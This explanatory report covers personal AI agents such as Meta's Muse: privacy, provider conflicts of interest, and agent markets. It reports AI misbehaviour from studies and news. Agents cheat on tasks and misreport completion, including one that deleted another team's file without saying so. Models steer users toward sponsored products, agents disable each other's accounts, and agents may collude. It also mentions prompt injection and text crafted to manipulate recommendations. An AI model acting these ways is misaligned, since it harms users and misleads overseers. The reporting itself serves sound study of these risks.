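Researchers have found several flaws since the launch, besides the one Wardle demonstrated. In September one researcher reported a weakness through the reward programme that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine. Meta responded by strengthening the product's safety warning, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). In October researchers were able to open 6,800 conversations that people had shared from Muse, some containing internal company documents. Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* that Meta then suspended the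 sharing feature. On 24 November, Fadilpašić (2026) described another chain of flaws that could have exposed private chats, in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*.

Researchers routinely find flaws in new software, and a flaw is not evidence that anyone has exploited it. Meta told Koebler that it was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private", and it seems to have acted quickly in most of these cases. But the escape flaws it rushed to fix before launch were serious enough that Zuckerberg heard about them, and more problems followed within weeks. A warning also leaves users to judge what they can safely connect, and they are badly placed to do so.

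Central hosting also makes the worst possible breach larger. Someone who broke out of Muse's virtual machines might reach the records of many users, while a break-in at a self-hosted agent would normally expose one household. But that household has no security team and may not notice the break-in.

### Courts and police

If a company can read an agent's memory, a court can order the company to hand it over. In 2025 a federal court in New York required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. That order lasted several months, and the court later told OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The users who wrote those conversations were not parties to the case and could do little to stop the disclosure.

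An agent's memory would be more revealing than a chat log, because it contains conclusions about the user as well as the user's own words. If a provider stores the memory, police could serve a warrant on the provider without the user's knowledge. If it is on a computer at home, police would normally have to go to the user for it. Storing the memory at home offers less protection if the agent uses a rented model, because the model's developer may keep copies of the text the model receives.

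### A machine that Meta cannot read

Meta's answer to several of these problems is the confidential virtual machine, in which the processor encrypts everything in working memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The company's staff and its other software can read only scrambled data. The user's files are encrypted too, with a key on her own device. Before her phone releases that key, it requests a signed fingerprint of the machine's software from the chip, a step called attestation. The phone sends the key, which lets the agent open the files, only if the fingerprint matches a trusted version. Different software would produce a different fingerprint, so the phone would not release the key.

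Meta already uses this approach in a simpler product. Incognito Chat, available in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, runs conversations with Meta's AI assistant in an isolated environment that the company cannot inspect. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat* largely praises the design, but notes that outsiders' means of verifying it are "still partial". Meta has promised a confidential option for Muse in 2026, but it was not yet available on 6 October, according to TIME.

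Muse is a harder case than Incognito Chat. Incognito Chat does not retain conversations, but an agent has to keep its files for years. Muse also installs tools and edits itself, while an attestation fingerprint covers only the software that the chip has measured. All Systems Go!'s *Running mutable OS images on Confidential VMs* (2026), the summary of a talk by Linux engineers, warns that moving an ordinary, changeable operating system into a confidential machine often resembles "security theater". The engineers think better design can help. Meta might, for instance, fingerprint only the fixed software outside the agent's cell.

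Software updates are a related problem. A phone can confirm that a machine is running version 12 of Meta's software, but it cannot tell whether version 12 secretly copies the user's files. Someone independent would have to examine each version. Sai Deep Tetali leads the OpenAI team that works on private infrastructure. The summary of his talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, argues that such systems offer stronger guarantees than policy alone, but it lists software updates among the unsolved problems.

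Encryption inside the machine does not protect data that leaves it. Muse's model runs on shared servers, so those servers would need similar protection, which Anthropic has explored for its own models under the name confidential inference. The airline would still see the booking, and Google would still hold the mail. A prompt injection would still work, because the agent would send the data out with its own permissions. Physical access is also a weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract protected keys from current server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. They needed access to the computer itself, which a provider always has.

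Even with these limits, a confidential Muse would be a considerable improvement. Staff would find casual snooping very difficult, and Meta could not give a court files it had no key to open. But Meta would also find it harder to notice someone using an agent to plan a fraud, since human reviewers could not read the conversations. As a partial remedy, Anthropic suggests running the model only after an automatic safety check has approved the request.

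### People who never signed up

Suppose the woman with the Tuesday appointments has a brother who has never installed Muse. He has emailed her about his divorce and appears in her photographs. Her agent can read those emails and keep a page on him, and he may never find out. TIME confirmed that Muse maps people who do not use it. Security researchers had already found it extracting information about users' contacts, according to a Wired report summarised in *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data* (Hutchinson, 2026). Non-users cannot opt out (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*). Children are in the same position. Only people aged 18 and over can use Muse (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*), but a parent's inbox is full of messages about their children from schools and doctors.

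Meta describes this as information about others that its users "choose to share". That is partly right, because a woman has always been free to discuss her brother's divorce with a friend. But an agent, unlike a friend, can read every email he ever sent her, write a summary and store it on a company's computers. He shared the news with his sister and doesn't know that, in Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient has changed.

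Other people's messages can reveal a lot about someone. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2019), James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell estimated that the posts of eight or nine of a Twitter user's contacts contain about as much information for predicting what that user will write as the user's own posts. Krištopaitytė warns that 3.9 billion users of Meta's products could feed Muse's memory. That figure is an upper limit, because only people who have set up a Muse have an agent taking notes, and they are still a very small share of Meta's users. Meta also says it keeps each user's data separate. If it ever combined the data, it could build a detailed profile of the brother from the data of his relatives, colleagues and former wife.

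European data protection law exempts people who keep notes about friends and family for purely personal purposes, but not companies that provide the means of doing so. The brother may therefore be able to ask Meta what it holds about him. British law has similar rules, which have applied to Muse since it launched in Britain. It is less clear how Meta could answer, because it would have to search the private machines of everyone who knows him, and it could not do so if those machines were confidential. Making the machines confidential would best protect his sister from Meta, but it would also make it harder for him to learn what her agent has recorded.

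### Does knowing more make an agent more useful?

The usual argument for accepting these risks is that an agent needs personal information to be useful, a claim that AP's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) makes in its title. An agent clearly needs access to the information a task involves, since it can't rebook a flight without seeing the booking. It is less clear that a long record of the user's habits, friendships and unspoken goals improves the agent's work.

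There is some evidence that knowing about a user's past might help an agent serve them better. *LaMP* (Alireza Salemi and colleagues, 2023) tested models on seven personalised tasks, such as predicting how someone would rate a product or writing a headline in a particular journalist's style. Giving the models a few relevant items from the person's past improved results by about 12% on average, and by more with additional training. These gains are modest, and they did not require a complete history.

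Models do not always make good use of what they know about a user. In *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), Bowen Jiang and colleagues gave models long records of conversations with simulated users whose tastes and circumstances changed over time, then asked them to choose the reply that best fitted the user's current situation. Even the leading models of the time chose correctly in only about half of cases. Newer models have probably improved, but an agent that relies on outdated information, such as a diet its user has given up, can be worse than one that has to ask.

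Personal information can also make a model too agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Shomik Jain and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that models were more likely to side with users when given this context. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect, increasing the measure of this tendency by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who ask an agent whether to send an angry letter may get worse advice if it has a lot of information about them.

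Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help but does not trust any commercial agent with his email or bank details. Few people will be that strict, and they may not need to be. The evidence favours giving an agent the facts a task requires, which users can do through permissions that expire. The evidence for hourly notes on a user's friendships is much weaker. A direct test would run the same agent on the same errands with and without those notes, then compare how many errands it completed and which private details it disclosed.

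## Whose interests does a personal agent serve?

A personal agent acts in its user's name, but its provider may earn more from some of its choices than from others. Nobody has shown that Muse or Dots steer users towards businesses that pay their providers. But in a 2026 study, most of the language models tested put a company's revenue ahead of the user's interest in many situations. Users rarely see enough of an agent's work to notice this. An agent can also fail both its user and its provider by cheating on the task, which two current models did in more than half of their test runs.

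### The principal-agent problem

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when a principal delegates work to an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied the idea in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) to managers who spend their shareholders' money, and they included the cost of monitoring an agent in the total cost of having one.

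Even an honest agent's interests can differ from the client's. An American estate agent earns a percentage of the sale price, so the agent gains when the seller gets more, but only slightly. If the agent spends several more weeks getting an extra $10,000 for the house, perhaps $150 of it reaches the agent. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008) that estate agents who sold their own homes kept them on the market 9.5 days longer than comparable houses and got 3.7% more for them.

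A language model doesn't earn commissions, but its provider may. The provider trains or chooses the model and decides what the harness shows it, so the provider's interests can affect what the agent picks. The user also sees less than someone selling a house does. If she asks for a hotel, the agent might compare 200 of them and show her three. Stripe, which runs the payment service Link, has Muse's users approve the total of each purchase in the chat, but the total doesn't show her which hotels the agent passed over. Muse's audit trail might show her that the agent opened another hotel's page, but probably not why it ranked that hotel lower.

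### What a fee does to a choice

A simple model shows how much a fee can affect an agent's choice. Suppose the agent picks the option with the highest value of u + λf, where u is the user's gain in dollars, f is the fee the provider receives, and λ (lambda) is the weight the agent puts on the fee. The agent serves only the user when λ is 0, and treats a dollar for the provider like a dollar for the user when λ is 1.

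Suppose an agent scores each hotel by adding the user's gain to λ times the fee the hotel pays the agent's provider. Hotel A would leave the user $40 better off and pays no fee. Hotel B would leave her $30 better off and pays $15. Hotel A scores 40 whatever λ is, while hotel B scores 30 + 15λ, so the agent switches to B once λ exceeds 10/15, or about 0.67. The user then loses $10, but nothing looks wrong to her because she still has a decent room at a fair price. At a λ of 0.7, the agent still gives her money more weight than the provider's, so a company could sincerely put its customers first and still cost them money.

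More generally, the agent picks B only if the user's loss is smaller than λ times the difference between the two fees. As long as λ is no higher than 1, she loses at most that difference on any one choice, so small fees can do only small harm each time. If every hotel paid the same fee, the ranking would not change. A percentage fee comes close to this. At 2%, a $300 room earns the provider only $2 more than a $200 room, which is enough to change the agent's choice only when the two rooms are almost equally good for the user.

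But the provider earns nothing if the user stays at home, so even a uniform fee biases the agent towards buying something. That bias may matter more than which hotel the agent chooses if the agent makes unprompted suggestions and records when its user responds to a nudge.

No provider is known to use such a formula, and λ need not appear anywhere in the code. If a company trained its model partly on which conversations led to revenue, training would strengthen whatever behaviour produced that revenue, without any engineer choosing a value for λ.

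### How providers earn money

Providers need revenue because agents are expensive to run. Muse's free tier allows up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) a week. UncoverAlpha (2026) reports in *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram* that this much use would cost about $155 a week, or roughly $8,000 a year, at Meta's list prices for developers. Most people use far less, and Meta's costs are presumably well below its prices, but free use still has to be funded.

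Before Muse existed, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf asked whose interests a personal agent would serve. In *On AI agents*, he recalled that the digital butlers promised in the 1990s never arrived because there was little money in them. People got recommendation systems instead, which he called "digital sales associates". He expected that agents would either cost too much for most people or depend on a subsidy, such as the resale of personal data. Meta's advertising profits subsidise Muse for now.

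Zuckerberg wants the planned fee on purchases to take over. In the interview behind Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, he called it "a very small cut", which is hard to reconcile with his hope of earning more than several hundred dollars a year from each American user. At an illustrative 2%, Meta would have to handle $15,000 of a person's purchases to collect $300. Muse would have to manage a large part of household spending, or Meta would have to raise the fee.

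Subscriptions remove the reason to favour hotel B, and a $20-a-month plan brings in $240 a year, compared with the roughly $67 that UncoverAlpha estimates Meta makes from each daily user worldwide. But they create a different conflict. Once the user has paid a flat price, each further search uses computing time and brings in no more money, so the provider gains if the agent settles early for an adequate hotel. The estate agents who sold their clients' houses too soon had much the same incentive. Companies without an advertising business can overreach too. UncoverAlpha notes that the start-up Instinct drew criticism for terms that gave it a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to users' data, and for an agent that sent an email without asking.

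OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the model writes. The test left out the Plus and Pro plans, which now include Dots. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would carry no advertising. It argues that if a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without advertisers can look into the causes, while one that depends on them has a reason to treat the remark as a chance to sell something. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so this argument also suits its own revenue model.

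An earlier OpenAI product came closer to the hotel example. In September 2025 the company introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a small fee on each sale. OpenAI said that the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed, but when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled the checkout. OpenAI said this was for the user's convenience, which is plausible because buying without leaving the chat is easier, but it also favoured the shops that paid OpenAI.

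### The case against platform agents

In *Get An Agent Who Works For You*, John Battelle (2026), a co-founder of Wired magazine, tells readers not to use agents from Meta, Google, Amazon or Apple. These are platform agents, which are personal agents controlled by a company that also runs a search, shopping, social or device business. Battelle thinks a good agent threatens each of those businesses because it ignores advertisements made for human eyes, is very good at finding the lowest price, and can work across devices. He therefore expects each company to build an agent that protects its existing profits. He also expects Muse to carry advertisements, and cites WhatsApp, where Meta introduced advertising in 2025 even though the founders had rejected it.

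Battelle is partly wrong to call advertising the foundation of all four companies' profits, since Apple makes most of its money from devices and services. His argument is strongest for Meta. Fortune (2026) likewise called Zuckerberg's plan a "hard sell" for a company whose core business is advertising. Business owners can already connect Muse to Meta's advertising systems, so it can help both people shopping for sofas and businesses advertising them. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* describes this link as an obvious way to recover the cost of the free tier.

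Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, does not dispute that people want a digital butler. But in *Your agent, whose interests?*, Azhar (2026) writes that if these butlers work, they will stand "between you and everything you buy". A better agent would then increase the conflict of interest, because its user would hand over more purchases and check fewer of them.

Meta says the user stays in charge. Besides the approvals and the promise about advertising data, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists free cover for damaged or lost items, refunds if the price drops and a return guarantee on eligible purchases through Link. Zuckerberg adds that Muse will pay for itself because it will "make you money and save you money". These protections are useful, but they concern data, consent and faulty goods, and none is a promise that fees won't affect how Muse ranks two hotels.

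Meta could also reply that users will leave an agent that wastes their money. This is probably true of large losses, but it is less persuasive for the $10 in the hotel example, which the user never learns about. Reviewers and competitors might still find the pattern by sending the same request to several agents, so Meta would take some risk by steering people heavily.

### What shopping agents choose

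In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues measured what influences a shopping agent's choices. They sent agents to buy things in a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The table shows how much some of these changes multiplied the odds that an agent picked a product, compared with an otherwise identical one. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled, and a figure below 1 means they fell.

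| Change to the product | No special instruction | Told to ignore position | Told to ignore position and put price first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed in the top row | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| "Sponsored" label | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| "Overall Pick" label | 8.9 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Price 10% lower | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The shop's own endorsement had by far the largest effect. When agents had no special instructions, an "Overall Pick" label offset a price about three times as high, if the pattern holds over so wide a range. A shop that awards such labels can therefore steer other people's agents without paying anybody. Placement in the top row raised a product's odds of being chosen by about 40% in runs from August 2025, but nearly doubled them in these runs, a month later. Users would have had no reason to suspect that their agents' behavior had changed.

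Instructions helped but had side effects. An agent told to put price first would accept a price only about 4% higher for an "Overall Pick". But it also gave customer ratings about three-quarters less weight, so its user might have ended up with a cheap product of poor quality. Telling an agent to ignore position reduced the advantage of the top row but did not remove it.

The "Sponsored" label lowered a product's odds of being chosen by about a fifth, which is encouraging. But the seller was paying the shop, and the agent's provider had no stake in the sale. Addison Wu and colleagues tested something closer to hotel B in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), where there was a commercial reason for the models to favour a sponsored product. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, recommended a sponsored option that cost almost twice as much in 83% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 interrupted purchases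 to bring up sponsored alternatives in 94% of cases. Both models are about a year old, and their successors may behave differently. Still, a model that avoids other companies' advertisements may follow its own operator's commercial instructions, and the provider would not have to retrain it first.

Sellers can also influence an agent through the wording of a product page. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju used an optimisation program to find strings of text that changed a model's recommendations. When they added such a string to the page of a fictitious coffee machine that the model had rarely recommended, the model often listed it first. The experiment used an older and weaker model, and developers now train models to resist this kind of manipulation.

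People are not good at noticing when a model's advice is commercial. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues gave 179 participants chatbots with no advertising, labelled advertising or hidden advertising. Participants struggled to spot advertisements embedded in the answers and tended to prefer answers with hidden advertising.

### Agents that cheat on the task

An agent can also fail a user without weighting u and f any worse. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them when an automatic check finds that a task is complete, and a model can learn to satisfy the check without doing the work. This is called reward hacking. If an agent reports that it has cancelled a gym membership when it has only closed the page, the user keeps paying and the provider loses her trust. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI scrapped, deceived users in this way.

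In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring program, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

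| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide enough that small differences near the top mean little. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance. That gap also complicates the case for self-hosting, because a user who runs an open-weight model to escape a provider's influence may get an agent that cheats more often. Gray Swan has its own conflict of interest, since it sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself under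 a written policy and publishes the data.

These rates don't measure how likely a dot is to mishandle an errand, because the scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat that most errands lack, and because Dots launched on the older GPT-6 Astra. Instructions also matter a great deal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents built on six leading models that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Someone who tells her agent to do whatever gets a form accepted might invite the same behaviour, and she can usually judge the result only by the agent's report that the job is done.

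### A legal duty of loyalty

Lawyers, doctors and trustees also know more than the people they serve, so the law makes them fiduciaries, who must put a client's interests before their own. Richard Whitt, a lawyer who used to work on policy at Google, wants similar duties for those who supply personal agents. In *Rise of the Knowmebots*, Whitt (2025) argues that without duties of care and loyalty, a personal agent risks becoming a "double agent" that appears to represent its user while covertly working for others. He takes the phrase from the security expert Bruce Schneier. Whitt distinguishes an agent's abilities from its relationship to its user, and he thinks companies have worked mostly on abilities.

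American law sets out the duties human agents owe their principals, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary, shows roughly what those duties would forbid if applied to AI agents. An agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business. Accepting Hotel B's $15 would break this rule even if the agent had picked B on its merits. An agent also may not act for the other side in a deal. UncoverAlpha expects Muse's first great success to be buying and selling on Facebook Marketplace, where Meta could be running the buyer's agent, the seller's agent and the marketplace itself. The duty of care requires reasonable competence and diligence, and a related duty requires the agent to pass on facts the principal would want to know, such as the deletion of another team's file. Software cannot owe legal duties, so these duties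 would have to bind the provider.

Under the same rules, a principal who knows the relevant facts can consent to a conflict of interest. This is sensible when a client discusses the conflict with her lawyer. With Muse, consent might only mean accepting one more paragraph in the terms of service. Disclosure can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of jars of coins, and paid some advisers more if the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice, and the people they advised did not discount it enough.

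In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper objection to an earlier proposal of this kind, which was aimed at social media companies. The directors of a company like Facebook already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company makes its money in ways that harm users, they argued, it cannot be loyal to both, and a vague duty to users might mainly improve its reputation. The objection applies fully to a provider that earns a fee each time its users spend, and less to one funded by subscriptions. An agent advocate would avoid the conflict instead of regulating it, because the user controls the agent and it is designed to serve that user alone.

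A regulator would also have to prove disloyalty. It could not obtain λ by subpoena, because a trained model does not contain λ as a separate number. An inspector could instead run the same hotel request hundreds of times, change only the fee that hotel B pays, and see whether the agent's choices change. Allouah and colleagues measured the effect of a label this way. But only the provider can change the fees its agent works with, so the law would have to guarantee the inspector access. The inspector would also have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

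Cost is the other common objection, and financial advice in Britain offers some evidence on it. Until the end of 2012, British advisers could take commission from the companies whose investments they recommended. After the regulator banned this, sales moved away from the products that had paid the highest commissions, which suggests that the commissions had distorted the advice. But clients now had to pay, and advisers lost interest in small accounts. The share of firms that required a portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015, according to the government's Financial Advice Market Review (2016).

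An agent costs much less per customer than a human adviser, so a ban on seller fees would probably exclude fewer people. It could still end the free tier that most Muse users rely on. Under a milder rule, providers could charge sellers but would have to charge the same fee to every seller of the same kind of product. Hotel B could then no longer pay to be recommended over hotel A, although the provider would still earn more when its agent suggested a trip than when it suggested a weekend at home.

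## What happens when millions of agents deal with one another?

When a personal agent asks a hotel for a room, the reply may soon come from the hotel's own agent. In tests, agents on both sides can strike good bargains, including small ones that people would never bother with. But they also tend to accept the first decent offer, can keep prices high without being told to, and often make the same mistake at the same time. No market of millions of personal agents exists yet, so most of the evidence comes from simulations with a few hundred agents at most. Many of the models in those simulations are already outdated.

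### Bargains that people now skip

Economists use the term transaction costs for the effort of finding someone to deal with, agreeing on terms and making sure the other side keeps to them. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that these costs explain why firms exist. A company employs a bookkeeper because finding one and negotiating the fee every morning would take too much effort. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he considered a world without transaction costs, where everyone knows who holds which rights. People there would always agree on the arrangement worth most to them jointly, whoever held the rights at the start.

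Suppose a man values drumming on Sunday mornings at $20, and his downstairs neighbour values quiet at $30. If he has the right to drum, she could pay him $25 to stop, and each would be $5 better off. But if the conversation costs either of them more than $5 in time and embarrassment, it won't happen. Two agents could negotiate the deal for a few cents' worth of computing, but each would need to have an estimate of how much its user values drumming or quiet, and most people would struggle to give one.

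In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to matter most for tasks that people would otherwise not attempt. An agent could start negotiating for a summer rental a year and a half ahead and keep trying, because waiting takes it almost no effort. Agents could also make some questions safer to ask. If job applicants and employers told their agents in advance to ask each other every legally permitted question, an applicant's question about maternity leave would reveal nothing about her plans.

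Cheap agents could also make it practical to match people in better ways. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure that could match tenants with flats. Each tenant applies to their first choice, and each landlord provisionally keeps the best applicant and rejects the others. Rejected tenants apply to the next flat on their lists, and this continues until every tenant either has a match or has run out of flats. At the end, no tenant and landlord would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The procedure needs a ranked list from everyone, but few people will rank 2,000 flats. Shahidi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model ranked a large set of tasks from workers' written descriptions of their tastes. Its rankings were more accurate than those people made themselves for smaller sets.

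If agents can find one another directly, people may also have less need for marketplaces such as Amazon, which charge sellers a fee and decide what buyers see first. *Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that agents from different companies could, in principle, make such platforms unnecessary. That depends on whether the agents can work together. If most of them are Muses on Meta's network, Meta could become the marketplace.

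Price differences between shops largely remained after the arrival of the internet, although many economists had expected them to disappear once anyone could compare prices. Shahidi and colleagues attribute this partly to sellers finding ways to make their prices harder to compare. Sellers may well make prices harder for agents to compare too.

### Auctions and a currency for agents

Two agents will sometimes compete for the same thing. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a hypothetical case in which two users' agents try to book the same accommodation for the same dates. One agent gives way, and the other compensates it in a special currency for agents. The agent that gave way can then spend this currency on a later request that matters more to its user.

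In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a room is worth $200 to a user, her agent should bid $200. A bid of $180 could lose the room to someone who bid $190, and a bid of $220 could win it at $210. The agent doesn't need to guess what others will bid. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so agents have to guess how far below the room's value they can bid and still win. A wrong guess can give the room to someone who values it less. But *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) found that in simulated markets where AI models competed for tasks, the value lost this way was often much smaller than the theoretical worst case.

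Either kind of auction favours people with more money. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested a remedy in a 1981 thought experiment, in which shipwrecked people divide an island by auction after each receives the same number of clamshells to bid with. An agent currency could work the same way if every user received an equal budget, but whoever issued it would have a good deal of power over everyone's agents.

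Tomašev and colleagues want agents to have a separate currency mainly for safety. They call linked markets in which agents trade with one another a "sandbox economy", and use "permeability" to mean how much it and the human economy can affect each other. As a warning, they cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated traders passed shares back and forth at high speed. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) recounts that nearly a trillion dollars of market value vanished within minutes before prices recovered. If agents traded in their own currency, and regulators limited its exchange for dollars, a crash in the agents' markets might not spread to the human economy.

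Complete separation would make the agents useless, since hotels expect payment in ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that no single company or government controls permeability, because it results from everyone's choices. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge without anyone designing it. So far they look right, as Muse already pays shops in dollars.

### When asking everyone costs nothing

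Low transaction costs can themselves cause trouble. In a city with 500 plumbers and 1,000 plumbing jobs a day, if each household phones three plumbers, a plumber gets an average of six calls a day and wins two jobs. If every household's agent contacts all 500, each plumber gets 1,000 enquiries a day and still wins an average of two jobs, so the chance that an enquiry leads to work falls from one in three to one in 500. A plumber's own agent can quote for a new tap, but someone has to inspect a damp wall in person, and the plumber can't tell which of the 1,000 households is serious.

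Economists call this congestion. Each household gains a little by asking one more plumber, but most of the burden falls on the plumbers and on other households waiting for an answer. Shahidi and colleagues already see it in the labour market, where employers report several times as many applications as in earlier years.

The textbook remedy is to charge for each request. If contacting a plumber cost 50 cents, an agent would do so only when it expected to save its user more than that, so it might ask five or ten plumbers but not 500. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, introduced a similar system that lets sites charge automated visitors for each page. Whoever sets such a charge also gains some control over whose agents can afford to make requests.

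### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Agents do not necessarily contact everyone they could. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market at Microsoft in which agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, send messages, receive proposals and pay. The customer gained the order's value to them minus the price, but if anything was missing, they got no value and still paid.

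When each agent received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading models still did better than a shopper who picked the cheapest place with the right menu and didn't ask about extras. This supports the hopeful view, because the agents had to find out about the extras by asking.

Customers did worse when their agents had more choice. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on a setting that allowed little reasoning, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found.

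The agents also accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. The researchers estimated that replying quickly gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so businesses in such a market would gain more from faster replies than from better food. Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but an agent that pays before the others arrive can't know whether they are.

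Developers have since replaced all of these models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the whole market with current ones. Narrower tests suggest that order still matters. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), from October, found that AI shopping agents strongly favoured whatever came first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test for booking agents, tries to measure a model's preferences only after the model has shown it can overcome this effect.

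Newer models also remain vulnerable to odd arguments. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) had two agents built on the same GPT-5 model trade coffee beans, and all 1,000 rounds ended in deals that benefited both. When the researchers gave the buyer bizarre arguments, such as an invented international treaty on coffee prices, the seller sometimes accepted a loss.

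Agents have also traded real goods. For Anthropic's *Project Deal*, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and how they liked to negotiate. Their agents bargained with one another in chat channels for a week, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals, although people with stronger models got better ones. The trial shows that the whole process can work, at least among colleagues with little reason to cheat one another.

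### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, and agents with different goals may come into conflict. Agents may also collude, cooperating when other people need them to compete. Anthropic's study *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) produced examples of all three with Claude agents.

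To test for miscoordination, Anthropic used a task in which only one member of the group knew some of the facts needed for the right answer. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 17% to about 85% depending on the model, because groups often failed to use these facts. This matters for any errand that several people's agents share, such as choosing a restaurant when only one agent knows about a nut allergy.

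Miscoordination can also occur when every agent behaves sensibly. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can repay a few customers at once but not all of them. A customer does best to leave their money in if they expect others to do the same, but to withdraw it first if they expect others to withdraw. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested agents built on seven leading models in this situation. No agent was told to cause trouble, yet 77% of the bank-run episodes ended in failure, as did 83% of episodes in which lenders had to decide whether to renew a borrower's debt. Personal agents that watch their users' savings all night could make bank runs happen faster than they do when people manage their own money.

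Anthropic placed three Claude agents in one software project with incompatible instructions and did not tell them about one another. *When AI Agents Clash*, a trade-press account, reports that the agents mistook the interference for deliberate obstruction and even disabled one another's accounts. How the conflict ended depended strongly on the generation of Claude. In one case the agents held a performance contest and the losers stood down, though the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself. A couple whose two agents manage one family calendar might see a milder version of this conflict.

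Collusion is harder to notice because nothing appears to go wrong. Suppose two shops each earn $5,000 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $9,000 a week until its rival matches the cut, and then both earn $3,000 a week. If the rival takes a month to react, the first shop earns an extra $16,000, which may be worth the price war. If the rival's agent reacts within an hour, the extra is only about $24. Neither shop then has much reason to cut prices, so customers keep paying the high price even though nobody has agreed to anything, which economists call tacit collusion.

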